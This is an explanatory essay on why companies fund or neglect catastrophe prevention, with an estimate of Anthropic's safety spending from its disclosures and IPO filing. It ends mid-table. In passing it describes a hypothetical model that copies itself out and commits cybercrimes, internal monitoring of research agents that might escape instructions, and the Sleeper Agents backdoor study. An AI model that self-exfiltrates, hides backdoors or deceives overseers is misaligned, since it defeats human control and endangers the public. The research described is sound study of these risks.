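# Private-sector spending on pandemic preparedness and nuclear safety compared with frontier AI safety budgets

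## Why a company pays, or does not pay, to prevent a catastrophe

The nuclear power, biotechnology and frontier AI industries sell products that could, in the worst case, hurt far more people than ever buy them. (Frontier AI refers to the most capable general-purpose AI models.) Companies in all three industries spend money on prevention, but the amounts vary enormously and do not correspond to how bad the worst case would be.

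Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind fund safety teams from their revenue and their investors' money, and operators of nuclear plants spend billions of dollars on plant safety. But hardly any company earns anything by preventing an engineered pandemic (an outbreak of a disease that somebody has deliberately made more dangerous), even though such a pandemic could kill many more people than a reactor accident. The difference probably has more to do with whether companies can recover the cost of prevention than with how much they care about humanity. A company has little reason besides conscience to spend on prevention unless it can recover the cost from a buyer or through the losses it avoids.

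### What the three industries sell, and what could go wrong

A frontier AI developer trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. It sells chatbot subscriptions and charges businesses by use when they build a model into their own software. The model that writes a customer's code might help a stranger make a biological weapon, or might act in ways that nobody authorised. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives the example of a model that copies itself to outside servers while still in testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. Nearly all the victims could be people who are not the developer's customers. Some experts fear much worse. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, has put the chance that AI leads to human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 percent, though experts disagree widely on such numbers.

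Biotechnology companies face different kinds of catastrophe. For a company that sells vaccines, the main concern is one it did nothing to cause, the spread of a new disease for which no vaccine exists. A company that sells made-to-order DNA to laboratories could contribute to a catastrophe by supplying the wrong customer with the makings of a dangerous virus. *The Four Pillars*, an essay on defence against biological catastrophe, estimates that pathogens engineered to cause harm could cause hundreds of millions of casualties, or billions. This is a judgement about what biology allows rather than a measurement, because nobody has observed such an event.

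A nuclear operator sells electricity and risks a core meltdown that releases radioactive material over the surrounding country. *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics* (Cooper, 2011) reported estimates of up to about $250 billion for the cost of the Fukushima accident in Japan, which essentially bankrupted the plant's owner, Tokyo Electric Power. Cooper is a critic of nuclear power, and his figure is near the top of the range of estimates from September 2011, $74 billion to $260 billion, but even $74 billion would ruin most utilities.

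From here on, "catastrophic risk" means a risk of harm to a large share of humanity. Reactor accidents don't meet this definition, but the comparison includes nuclear power because a single accident can cost more than the responsible company is worth, and companies in the industry still spend heavily on prevention.

### Who bears the harm, and who pays to prevent it

An externality is a cost or benefit of a sale that falls on someone other than the buyer or seller. Fallout from a nuclear plant on a neighbouring town is a negative externality of selling electricity. Vaccination has a positive externality because a vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, who pay nothing for that protection.

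Courts can make a firm bear some of its negative externalities by ordering it to compensate the victims, but only up to what the firm and its insurers can pay. The harm beyond that amount is called the liability gap. If an accident does $100 billion of damage and the firm and its insurers can pay $15 billion, the gap is $85 billion, and the victims or taxpayers absorb it. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because victims can win in court without being able to collect all they are owed.

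A company can also escape liability if it is never brought to court. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, call such a company a "disappearing defendant" and distinguish it from the judgment-proof firm. They note that both cases result in an externality and too little precaution. The disappearing defendant matters a good deal for biology, because if investigators cannot establish where a virus came from, the company that shipped the DNA escapes liability however rich it is.

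A commercial funder is a firm that pays for protection because it expects to earn more, or lose less, by doing so. A charitable foundation that funds the same work is an outside funder, and is concerned instead with whether its money will add anything. One guide is neglectedness, meaning how few resources already go to a problem. The reasoning is that people do the cheap and obvious work first, so an extra dollar usually achieves more where less has been spent. This is only a rule of thumb, since a problem may also receive little money because nobody has found anything worth paying for.

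### The firm's choice as a formula

Suppose that a firm decides each year how much to spend on safety, and call that amount s. A firm that cares only about money picks the s that makes this expression as large as possible:

B(s) − s − p(s) · min(L, W)

B(s) is the revenue the firm gains because its product is safer, after the cost of serving the extra customers. The chance of a disaster in that year is p(s), which falls as spending rises. L is the total harm a disaster would do, W is the most that the firm and its insurers can pay, and min(L, W) is the smaller of the two. Society's sum is the same except that its last term uses L instead of min(L, W), and everything below about liability follows from that difference.

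The idea behind the last term comes from *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), the first formal analysis of the subject. It considers a person with assets y who puts effort x into precautions and might cause an accident with harm far greater than y. Without an accident, the person ends up with y − x. An accident takes all the assets, and the effort has still been spent, which leaves −x. If the probability of an accident is p(x), the expected outcome is y − x − p(x)·y, which does not depend on the size of the harm. In Shavell's illustration, an injurer with $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 exactly like a liability of $30,000.

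For example, a safety measure might cost $10 million a year and halve a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000 of a disaster that would do $1 trillion in harm. The measure would cut the expected harm from $1 billion to $500 million a year, so it would be worth $500 million a year to society, fifty times its cost.

The firm, however, can lose only $10 billion. Its expected loss is $10 million a year without the measure and $5 million with it, so it declines to spend $10 million to save $5 million. If the measure also brings in $8 million of sales from customers who want a better product, the firm gains $13 million for its $10 million, and it pays. The danger is the same in both cases, but an outsider who saw only the second might well conclude that the firm took catastrophe seriously, even though most of its gain came from sales.

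Without any sales, the firm would accept a measure of this kind only at a price below $5 million, while society should accept it at any price up to $500 million. The ratio between those limits, 1 to 100, is W divided by L. The liability gap reduces the firm's motive to be careful by that proportion but doesn't eliminate it, so the firm still takes cheap precautions but skips expensive ones.

The trillion-dollar figure is hypothetical but plausible. Cooper took a study of American reactor accidents done soon after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident in Pennsylvania and multiplied its results by five to account for inflation, population growth and higher property values. His estimate was more than $400 billion for an average severe accident and as much as $1.5 trillion near the largest cities. The method is crude, but even an estimate several times too high would still leave most of the gap.

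### Liability rules and insurance

A liability gap also distorts the earlier decision whether to enter the business. Shavell imagined an electric utility with assets of $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing losses in the billions, because it has only the $100 million to lose. According to Cooper, General Electric said when the industry was starting up that it would not build reactors "with a cloud of bankruptcy hanging over its head", and the US Congress responded by capping liability. The two cases are consistent, because General Electric had many other businesses to lose and its large W deterred it.

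A firm's incentive to prevent accidents also depends on the legal rule. The example above assumed strict liability, under which the firm pays for any accident it causes, however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, the firm pays only if it failed to take due care. If a court would regard the $10 million measure as due care, a firm that adopts it owes nothing after an accident. Its expected loss then falls from $10 million to zero instead of to $5 million, so the measure just breaks even. Shavell proved more generally that a firm starts taking due care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability. But a negligence rule requires a court to determine what due care was, which is feasible for a reactor but difficult for an AI model of a kind that did not exist two years earlier.

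Firms with a liability gap have little reason to buy insurance, even though it would raise W. If Shavell's injurer with $30,000 took out full cover for $100,000, seven-tenths of the premium would go towards losses that would otherwise have fallen on somebody else. A risk-neutral buyer will therefore buy no cover. That is the case for making insurance compulsory, but Shavell (2005) set out the drawbacks in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*. A requirement to hold assets or insurance can keep out small firms whose activity is worthwhile. And insurance gives firms more reason to be careful only if the insurer can observe precautions and set the price accordingly. An insurer who can't tell how well a utility trains its reactor operators will charge the same premium either way, so the premium gives the utility no reason to spend more on training.

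Trout also estimates that a single company can buy at most about $20 billion of commercial insurance, based on the largest policies that airlines and nuclear operators hold. That happens to be the value of W at which the firm in the worked example breaks even without any extra sales. A $20 billion policy would cover one-fiftieth of a $1 trillion harm.

### Why a vaccine maker's problem is different

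None of this helps much with vaccines. A vaccine maker does not cause the pandemic, so no court will hold it liable for the damage, and the last term of the formula is zero. Making the company richer or better insured would not change its decision. The decision depends on B, which depends on buyers, and they mostly appear in an emergency, if at all.

A 2020 article in the IMF's magazine *Finance & Development* put the research behind one successful vaccine, including the cost of failures along the way, at $200 million to $500 million, and the factory at $500 million to $1.5 billion. The company must spend this total of $700 million to $2 billion before it knows whether there will be an outbreak. The same scientists and money could instead go into a treatment for a chronic disease, which patients need every year. Even a company that likes the vaccine project has reason to wait until the expected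 profit covers both the cost and the value of keeping its options open, but a vaccine delayed this way would come too late for the pandemic.

A vaccine also protects people whom the vaccinated person would otherwise have infected, but the company isn't paid for that benefit, because people and insurers pay only to protect the person vaccinated. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* (Monrad, Sandbrink and Cherian, 2021) describes a further problem. A vaccine that arrives early enough can stop an outbreak while it is still small, so few people need a dose and the company sells little of it.

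Vaccines can make money. Monrad and colleagues mention Pfizer's pneumococcal vaccine and Merck's human papillomavirus vaccine, each with a market worth billions. But these vaccines protect against infections that are always around, so there is demand for them every year.

A DNA-synthesis company could contribute to a catastrophe, so the liability term does apply to it in principle, but its W is very small compared with an enormous L, and there is a fair chance that nobody ever traces the order. Grouping it with vaccine makers as "biotechnology" hides the fact that the two need different remedies, since the DNA-synthesis company needs a reason to be careful and the vaccine maker needs a customer.

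### Where the formula is too simple

The most serious objection is that W should include expected future profits, because the owners of a bankrupt company lose those as well as its current assets. Expected profits make up most of an AI developer's value. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, a figure now well out of date. If W is $300 billion in the worked example, halving the risk is worth $150 million a year to the owners, so they would buy the $10 million measure without any help from customers. They would still turn down a $200 million measure that society should want, but the gap between the owners' interests and society's is much narrower than it looked.

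Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, treated AI developers' inability to pay as a leading reason for compulsory insurance. A year later, to his own surprise, he changed his mind about its importance. His intuition in the later article is that the heads of OpenAI and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, would not behave much differently if the law made their firms keep $20 billion in cash for accidents. (He works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he might have been expected to lean the other way.) However, he chose $20 billion because he wanted a sum that insurers could cover. Alphabet or Microsoft could survive a loss of that size, but no one could pay for harm to a large share of humanity, so the liability gap remains about as wide as it can be for catastrophic risks in the sense used here.

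The hope of future profits can also work against safety. Trout draws on a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric, in which a firm can fail because of an accident or because of poor business. If accidents are the main threat, the firm may take even more care than society needs. If it is more likely to run out of money, each dollar spent on safety brings it closer to insolvency, and it takes less care than the liability gap alone would predict. A startup spending cash quickly in a race with its rivals is much more like the second kind of firm. Trout thinks that this pressure, together with the race itself, distorts AI developers' choices at least as much as any shortage of assets.

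Governments cannot credibly promise to let an important industry collapse or to leave disaster victims without help. A firm that expects a rescue therefore has less to lose than its balance sheet suggests.

Some of the damage from an accident falls on competitors. According to Cooper, after Three Mile Island the cost of building reactors in the United States rose by about two-thirds compared with the earlier upward trend, and companies that had nothing to do with the accident paid the increase. The formula counts only a firm's own losses. It also undervalues safety research because it leaves out the benefit to rivals, who can read the results and use them for free.

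All this assumes that the firm knows p, but with a new technology it does not. Trout's earlier paper describes a winner's curse, in which the companies that get ahead are likely to be the ones that most underestimate the danger. A firm that believes the risk is 1 in 10,000 when it is really 1 in 1,000 will value the measure in the example at $500,000, a tenth of what it is worth to the firm alone. The calculation also leaves out conscience. Some founders of AI companies say they expect their technology to decide the future of humanity, and people who believe that may well spend more on safety than any profit calculation would justify, though they may also be in more of a hurry.

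The formula can show where outside pressure could change how much a company spends on safety, but it can't predict that budget precisely.

### Four sources of payment

Trout observes that safety work on AI is hard to separate from work on product quality, because a chatbot that makes things up annoys its users and the company that fixes the fault wins business. The same holds for most accidents that are frequent and hurt the buyer. It does not hold for accidents that are very rare or hurt somebody else, because preventing them gives the company little to advertise. Customers pay only for safety they can see. Economic models of product safety generally find that the less buyers can tell about a product's risks, the further the maker's care falls short.

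A government can buy protection on behalf of people who would benefit from it but would never pay for it individually. Existing vaccines against rare epidemic diseases came about this way. The government can pay for the research in advance (push funding) or promise to buy or reward the finished product (pull funding), and the company can treat either as revenue.

Licensing gives owners a separate reason to pay for safety, because a regulator can close a plant before a disaster happens. Suppose that skipping the $10 million measure creates a one-in-ten chance each year that an inspector shuts a plant worth $1 billion to its owner. The expected loss is $100 million, twenty times the $5 million that the owner stood to save by making the disaster itself less likely. The owner will therefore pay for the measure even without believing that the disaster could happen, as long as an inspector can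 check compliance.

Under shared liability, each firm must pay part of the cost of the others' accidents. This enlarges the pool of money for victims and gives every firm a reason to monitor the others. American nuclear operators inspect one another through a common body. Trout's 2024 paper attributes its success to peer pressure, the threat of regulation, and fragile public trust, which one operator could lose for the whole industry.

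The risk of an engineered pandemic gives a company little reason to pay for prevention. Laboratories gain nothing from having a DNA supplier check their orders, and a firm that nobody can trace to a pandemic will not share liability for it. Apart from charities, the main source of money has been government purchasing. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, reports that funding for pandemic preparedness is falling around the world, with large cuts in the United States and similar trends in Europe.

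## How much frontier AI developers spend on safety

A developer's in-house safety budget is what it spends on staff, computing power and other resources to make its own models safe. Anthropic has published more about its safety budget than its rivals have, but only a percentage for a single week and a set of accounts that don't list safety spending separately. Any estimate in dollars has to combine the two and rely partly on guesses.

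### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026, reports how the company divides its computing power (compute). According to Soni's Reuters coverage of the post, about 6 percent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. Anthropic called the figure conservative because it excluded work that did as much to make models more powerful as to make them safer.

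Anthropic chose the week, classified its own projects and calculated the figures itself. A week with a big training run would show a lower safety share than a quiet week, even if the safety teams did the same work in both. The company plans to let outside evaluators monitor such figures, so better ones may follow.

News reports disagree about what a second figure, 12 percent, measures. Soni, Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* and The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* treat it as the safety share of the research that AI itself carries out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026), which dates the sample week to 13–20 July, instead says that AI-driven research used 12 percent of all research compute, which would not be a measure of safety work. The first reading is more likely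 because most reporters took the figure that way. The second is possible because, according to EconoTimes, Anthropic discussed limiting the compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require measuring how much they use. The estimate below needs only the 6 percent figure.

The accounts come from Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company must file in the United States before selling shares to the public. The Indian Express reported in September that the draft gave no figure for safety research. Anthropic told investors that the returns on its safety spending were unclear, and that safety research competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

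Anthropic publicly filed for an IPO on 26 October. The Tom's Hardware article *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* divides the compute bill in the filing between serving customers, free access, and a remainder for training, research and internal use. The breakdown has no entry for safety. An amended version would normally fill in the filing's remaining blanks before the sale, but the blanks that Tom's Hardware lists concern items such as total purchase commitments and third-quarter revenue.

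A prospectus is an awkward place to look for a safety budget, because a company has some reason to reassure investors that it won't give up profit. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, read the filing closely and thought Anthropic was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. In a post for people who worry about the pace of AI, the company has a reason to exaggerate that willingness.

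### From a percentage to dollars

The compute part of the annual budget is a product of three numbers, doubled:

annual safety compute = 2 × C × r × q

C is what the company spends on compute in half a year, r is the share of that compute used for research, and q is the share of research compute used for safety. Multiplying by 2 converts the half-year amount to an annual one.

Of the three values, C is the best supported. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Boasts $16B In H1 Sales Despite $80.7B Net Loss*. The available figure for q is the 6 percent.

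Without the public accounts, one would have to guess r, the share of compute spending that goes to research, and half is a natural guess. Research compute would then be $4.47 billion, and 6 percent of that is about $270 million, or roughly $540 million a year.

The filing makes it possible to estimate, rather than guess, how much went to training, research and internal use. From the $8.95 billion total, Tom's Hardware subtracts the $2.38 billion that Anthropic spent on serving paying customers and $640 million, the most that free access to Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, could have cost. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, or 66 percent of the total. Six percent of $5.93 billion is about $356 million for the half-year, which raises the annual figure to roughly $710 million.

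Changing the assumptions behind the 66 percent does not alter the overall picture much. The share would be higher if free access cost less than the maximum. If free access cost nothing, the remainder would be $6.57 billion and the annual safety figure $790 million. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, interprets the same filing slightly differently and attributes no more than 27 to 38 percent of compute spending to paying customers. The top of that range leaves 62 percent for everything else, or $670 million a year for safety if all of that were research.

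A bigger worry is that "internal use" presumably includes tasks such as legal drafting and sales emails, which Anthropic may well have left out of "AI research" when it calculated the 6 percent. If such tasks made up a quarter of the $5.93 billion, the annual figure would fall to about $530 million, almost exactly the same as the estimate based on the crude guess of a half.

The sample week also fell just after the half-year the accounts cover, so the calculation treats one week in July as typical of January to June. Doubling a half-year's spending is a poor guide to the full year when spending grows this fast. Anthropic spent $2.33 billion on compute in the first half of 2025 and, from the full-year total of $7.33 billion, about $5 billion in the second. Compute in the first half of 2026 cost about 1.8 times as much as in the half-year before. If the second half of 2026 grows by the same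 factor, compute for the calendar year will come to about $25 billion, including about $1 billion for safety. The $710 million is best understood as an annual rate at the first half's pace.

The $356 million of safety compute was about 4 percent of all Anthropic's compute and about 2.2 percent of its revenue, which was $16.29 billion in the half-year. Anthropic's operating loss for the same period was $693 million, and would have been about half as large without the safety compute. The expense is significant for a company about to sell its shares, but Anthropic could absorb it, since by Mowshowitz's account it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

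The purchase price may also understate what Anthropic gives up. The company told investors that customers want more compute than it has, so chips running safety experiments could have been earning money. In the first half of 2026, it took in about $6.80 of revenue for every dollar of compute used to serve customers. At that rate, $356 million of safety compute would have brought in about $2.4 billion. That estimate is surely too high, because an average overstates what the next customer would pay and because Anthropic might well have used the freed chips for capability research instead. Forgone revenue is still a reasonable way to think about the cost, and Gan's model values safety compute in much the same way, by the services that customers go without.

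### What counts as safety spending

The 6 percent figure depends on separating safety research from capability research, which nobody has managed to do cleanly. As Trout observed, much of the work that makes a model safer also makes it a better product.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter line between safety and capability work than Anthropic's. Developers would log every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals for an outside auditor to check. A job would count as capability work if it had any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helped safety. Anthropic counted a job as capability work when the two benefits were equal, so a project that was mostly about safety but also improved the product somewhat would presumably have counted as safety work. The 6 percent would probably be smaller under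 Dean and Larsen's rule. It would be larger under a looser rule that credited half of every mixed project to safety, by an amount that depends on how much mixed work there is.

Dean and Larsen's scheme also has a separate category for safeguard classifiers, which are smaller models that watch for misuse, such as a customer asking for help with a weapon. Classifiers run alongside the product, so a count of research compute could miss them. In a made-up example of a disclosure, Dean and Larsen put 64 percent of compute into capability research, 4 percent into other research and 4 percent into classifiers. The other research is about 6 percent of all research compute in the example, which happens to match Anthropic's figure. If classifiers also took 4 percent of Anthropic's total compute, they would add $720 million a year and double the estimate. The 4 percent is invented, so it isn't evidence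 of what Anthropic spends on classifiers.

Monitoring inside the company is harder still to classify. Soni reports that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time in August on Anthropic's main internal platform. The company screened every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. Many safety researchers fear agents that escape their instructions, but any firm with 30,000 agents of uncertain reliability would check on them for ordinary commercial reasons. Ghaffary's Bloomberg report, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, describes the whole 6 to 12 percent as going toward "safety monitoring", which suggests that the figure includes some of this checking. Other reports of the same post refer to safety work in general.

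Ghaffary also describes the 6 to 12 percent as a share of Anthropic's "computing resources", whereas Soni describes it as a share of research compute. If "computing resources" means all of Anthropic's compute, that share would be $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year.

Some spending serves a public purpose but does little to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic has committed $200 million to work with governments on how AI changes economies and societies, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. It seems right to leave this money out of the estimate, because a study of unemployment does not make a model less likely to help somebody build a biological weapon. Including it would raise the estimate by more than a quarter if Anthropic paid it all in one year.

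Applying the same reasoning strictly would exclude much of the 6 percent. Stopping a model from inventing legal citations, for example, is useful safety work but has little to do with catastrophic risk. Anthropic's figure does not separate this kind of work from work on catastrophic risk.

The table shows how the annual figure for safety research compute changes with the two uncertain inputs. The 3 percent and 12 percent columns are illustrations. The 3 percent column assumes that only half of the reported safety work concerns catastrophic risk. The 12 percent column assumes that Anthropic excluded an amount of mixed work equal to the safety work it counted, and includes all of it. This figure is unrelated to the disputed 12 percent in the news reports.

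| Share of compute that goes to research | 3% to safety | 6% to safety | 12% to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a guess) | $270 million | $540 million | $1.07 billion |
| 66% (Tom's Hardware) | $360 million | $710 million | $1.42 billion |
| 73% (everything except paying customers) | $390 million | $790 million | $1.58 billion |

The estimate of safety spending changes fourfold along a row of the table but by less than half down a column. A better definition of safety spending would therefore reduce the uncertainty more than better accounts would.

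An audit might not settle the question either. Dean and Larsen think that, with extra safeguards, auditors could keep the error in a compute disclosure to about 6 percent when a company is trying hard to mislead them. That error is tolerable for checking whether a developer has really slowed down, because capability research uses something like two-thirds of all compute. But Anthropic's safety research uses only about 4 percent of its compute, so if the error is a share of total compute, it could be larger than the amount being measured. As a partial remedy, Dean and Larsen suggest that the developer publish descriptions of perhaps 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects, so that readers can judge whether the label fits.

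### Adding the people

Compute is only part of the safety budget. Business Today notes Anthropic's caveat that some safety research relies more on human expertise than on computing power. For example, when a researcher spends a month working out how a model might deceive its overseers, most of the cost is salary.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, but the number who work on safety can't be determined from that total. If 5 to 10 percent did, that would be 265 to 530 people. At an assumed $1 million each per year, including equity and overheads, they would cost about $270 million to $530 million a year. Both the percentage and the cost per person are guesses, and the cost per person could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

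Adding staff costs to the $710 million of compute gives a total of roughly $1 billion to $1.2 billion a year at the pace of early 2026. Counting only work on catastrophic risk, and taking half of both the compute and the lower staff figure, would give about $500 million. Counting mixed research, adding classifiers at the invented 4 percent and using the higher staff figure would give about $2.7 billion. A billion dollars is a fair central guess, but anyone who quotes it should also quote the range.

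In 2024 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for developers to put at least a third of their AI research budgets into safety and ethical use. A third of Anthropic's research compute would be about $4 billion a year, more than five times the central estimate for its safety compute. Their target also covers ethical use, so the gap on safety alone is probably a little smaller.

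### OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

The same calculation cannot be done for the other large developers, because no equivalent of the 6 percent figure is public. Anthropic has suggested that they publish comparable measurements.

In July 2023, OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to the problem of keeping AI systems much smarter than people under control. It set up a team called Superalignment to work on this. The team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote as he left that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported that month, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20 percent.

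The pledge was also smaller than it sounds, because it covered only the chips OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If the company's compute had doubled every year after that, which is slow by the industry's recent standards, it would have had eight times as much by July 2026. A fifth of the 2023 stock would then have been 2.5 percent of the total, so even if OpenAI had kept the pledge in full, the share would have been smaller than the 4 percent that Anthropic seems to devote to safety research. The pledge would have been a very large commitment in the first year or two, when the team reportedly went short of compute.

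*Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a commentary on AI companies' finances by capefearadvisors, reports that OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion in 2025. It cites audited accounts that reached the press but that OpenAI did not file. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, puts OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026 at about $50 billion in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If OpenAI gave safety research 4 percent of its compute, the same share as Anthropic, that would be worth $2 billion, though this does not indicate what OpenAI actually spends.

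Safety spending is harder to estimate for Google DeepMind and Meta, because Google and Meta also use their chips for advertising, search or video. Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had the equivalent of between 1 million and 2.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip used as a common unit) at the end of 2025. The range is wide because outsiders can't see how Google splits its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and other uses. Even if DeepMind disclosed the percentage it spends on safety, the dollar figure would be uncertain by a factor of 2.5.

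xAI, now SpaceXAI, probably had the least compute of the five developers that Epoch AI compares. The method in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) covers the compute each developer uses for research and for inference (running finished models). Together these correspond to C, but measured in computing power instead of dollars, so an estimate for any of these companies would still need both r and q.

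### Counting people and counting papers

Two other measures of the effort don't use compute. In a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) gave what she called a rough estimate, based on the companies' staffing, that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. A large airliner on that route seats perhaps 300 to 400 people, who would cost $300 million to $400 million a year at the same assumed $1 million each.

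This count is hard to reconcile with a high estimate of Anthropic's safety staff. Even if everyone counted worked at Anthropic, they would make up no more than about 7 or 8 percent of its 5,300 employees, and some of them must work at OpenAI. The 5 percent assumption therefore looks more plausible than the 10 percent one, and even 5 percent may be too high. However, the companies have grown since March, and the count depends on who qualifies as a safety worker. For example, an engineer who builds the filter that blocks questions about nerve agents may appear in the records as an ordinary software engineer.

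Headcount is also becoming a worse measure as AI does more of the research. With 30,000 agents at work inside Anthropic, a small human team can run a large programme of experiments, and the cost appears in the compute bill. If Soni's reading of the 12 percent is right, AI-run research devotes about twice as large a share to safety as Anthropic's research as a whole, and headcount would not show this.

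In *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?*, Lennart Finke looked at publications instead. He collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 entries from DeepMind's index of papers, dated up to 2025. He used a Google model to estimate from each title the probability that the publication was about safety, then rounded that to a yes or a no. He fitted a curve to each company's results to see how the safety share changed over time.

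The safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company comes mainly from its work around 2023, and that someone judging only by recent output might rank it level with OpenAI.

Finke acknowledged that the link between this measure and what he cared about was doubtful. A paper that took a year and thousands of chips counts the same as a short blog post, and companies differ in what they put on their front pages. Readers soon pointed out that his program had not searched a separate site where Anthropic publishes much of its safety research, so at least some of the decline may come from where the company posts its work. Finke agreed that he needed to redo the analysis.

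Another reader raised an objection that better data would not resolve. Frontier developers rarely publish research that makes their best models more capable, because rivals would copy it, but they lose little by publishing safety work. A company could therefore spend 95 percent of its research budget on capability and still publish mostly safety papers. DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a great deal of science unrelated to chatbots, which lowers the safety share of its publications. The publication counts are close to useless for estimating a budget. They might reveal a change of direction within one company if its publishing habits stayed the same, but Anthropic's apparently changed.

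## Which AI safety work the product pays for

Anthropic spends roughly $1 billion a year on safety, and it would spend some of that even if nobody there worried about a catastrophe, because the same work makes Claude easier to sell. No developer publishes its safety budget by type of work, so outsiders can't calculate the commercial share. But they can sort the work by how much of its cost sales cover, and test that sorting against several expensive decisions developers made in 2026.

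### Why businesses pay for a controllable model

A bank that lets an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) work on its software wants the agent to follow instructions and leave everything else alone. Suppose the agent does 10,000 tasks a year, and one in 1,000 goes wrong and costs $5,000 to repair. These accidents cost the bank $50,000 a year, so a model that causes half as many is worth up to $25,000 more a year. According to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026), Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September. If each paid $25,000 extra, Anthropic would collect about $300 million more a year. The accident figures are invented, but they illustrate how customers paying for ordinary reliability could fund a good part of a safety budget.

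Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports a stronger claim by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, and that the world needs models with the same qualities to avoid disaster. If he is right, a developer will do much of the necessary safety work in pursuit of sales. In a September 2026 essay quoted in NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, he wrote that Anthropic had tried "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

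Anthropic's growth is consistent with this, but customers may have come for Claude's skill at programming. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that open models, which anyone can download and run, handled 13 percent of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April and more than half in August. Users can strip the safeguards from an open model, so safeguards probably didn't determine where most of that traffic went. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending on the platform. Its customers are paying a premium, but the figures don't show how much of it is for control.

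The argument also depends on what "control" means. Customers want a model that obeys them, but preventing a catastrophe sometimes requires a model that refuses, for example when a customer is trying to make a virus more contagious. Customers also judge a model by its everyday behaviour, which may reveal little about what it would do in a situation that arises once in ten million tasks.

### Training on human feedback

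Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the best example of safety research that became a product. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which addressed a safety problem. Many goals are easy to recognise but hard to write as a formula, and a system trained on a bad formula learns to do the wrong thing. The researchers instead showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the goal. About 900 of these comparisons were enough to teach the robot a backflip.

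For a language model, people first write good answers to sample requests, and the model learns to imitate them. The model then produces several answers to each new request, and people rank the answers. A second model, called the reward model, learns to predict those rankings by giving each answer a score r. It treats the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

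The chance is 50 percent if the scores are equal and 73 percent if A scores 2 and B scores 1. Finally, the developer trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI tested this method in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. Applying the method to a model of GPT-3's size took less than 2 percent of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3. OpenAI used nearly the same method for ChatGPT, which it released later that year. Any company that wanted to sell a chatbot would have paid for this work, even if it wasn't worried that AI could cause human extinction.

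The original research also helped start a commercial race, so whether it made the world safer is a separate question. Christiano defended it in 2023, arguing that researchers needed basic fixes before they could work on harder problems, and that others would soon have used the method anyway.

In RLHF, people can reward only what they can see, and this limit matters for Amodei's argument. In 2023, Vox reported that Evan Hubinger at Anthropic was building a deliberately deceptive version of Claude to test whether RLHF would remove the deception. The model's secret goal was to use the word "paperclip" as often as possible. Hubinger and his colleagues published the results of this line of work in January 2024 as *Sleeper Agents*. One of their models wrote safe code when told that the year was 2023 and inserted security holes when told that it was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove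 this behaviour, which a customer using such a model in 2023 would not have seen.

### Sorting safety work by who gains

The table sorts safety work by how much of its cost a developer could expect to recover. It separates filters against ordinary misuse from filters against biological weapons because customers respond to them very differently.

| Type of work | Who gains most | Would a firm fund it without concern for catastrophe? |
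|---|---|---|
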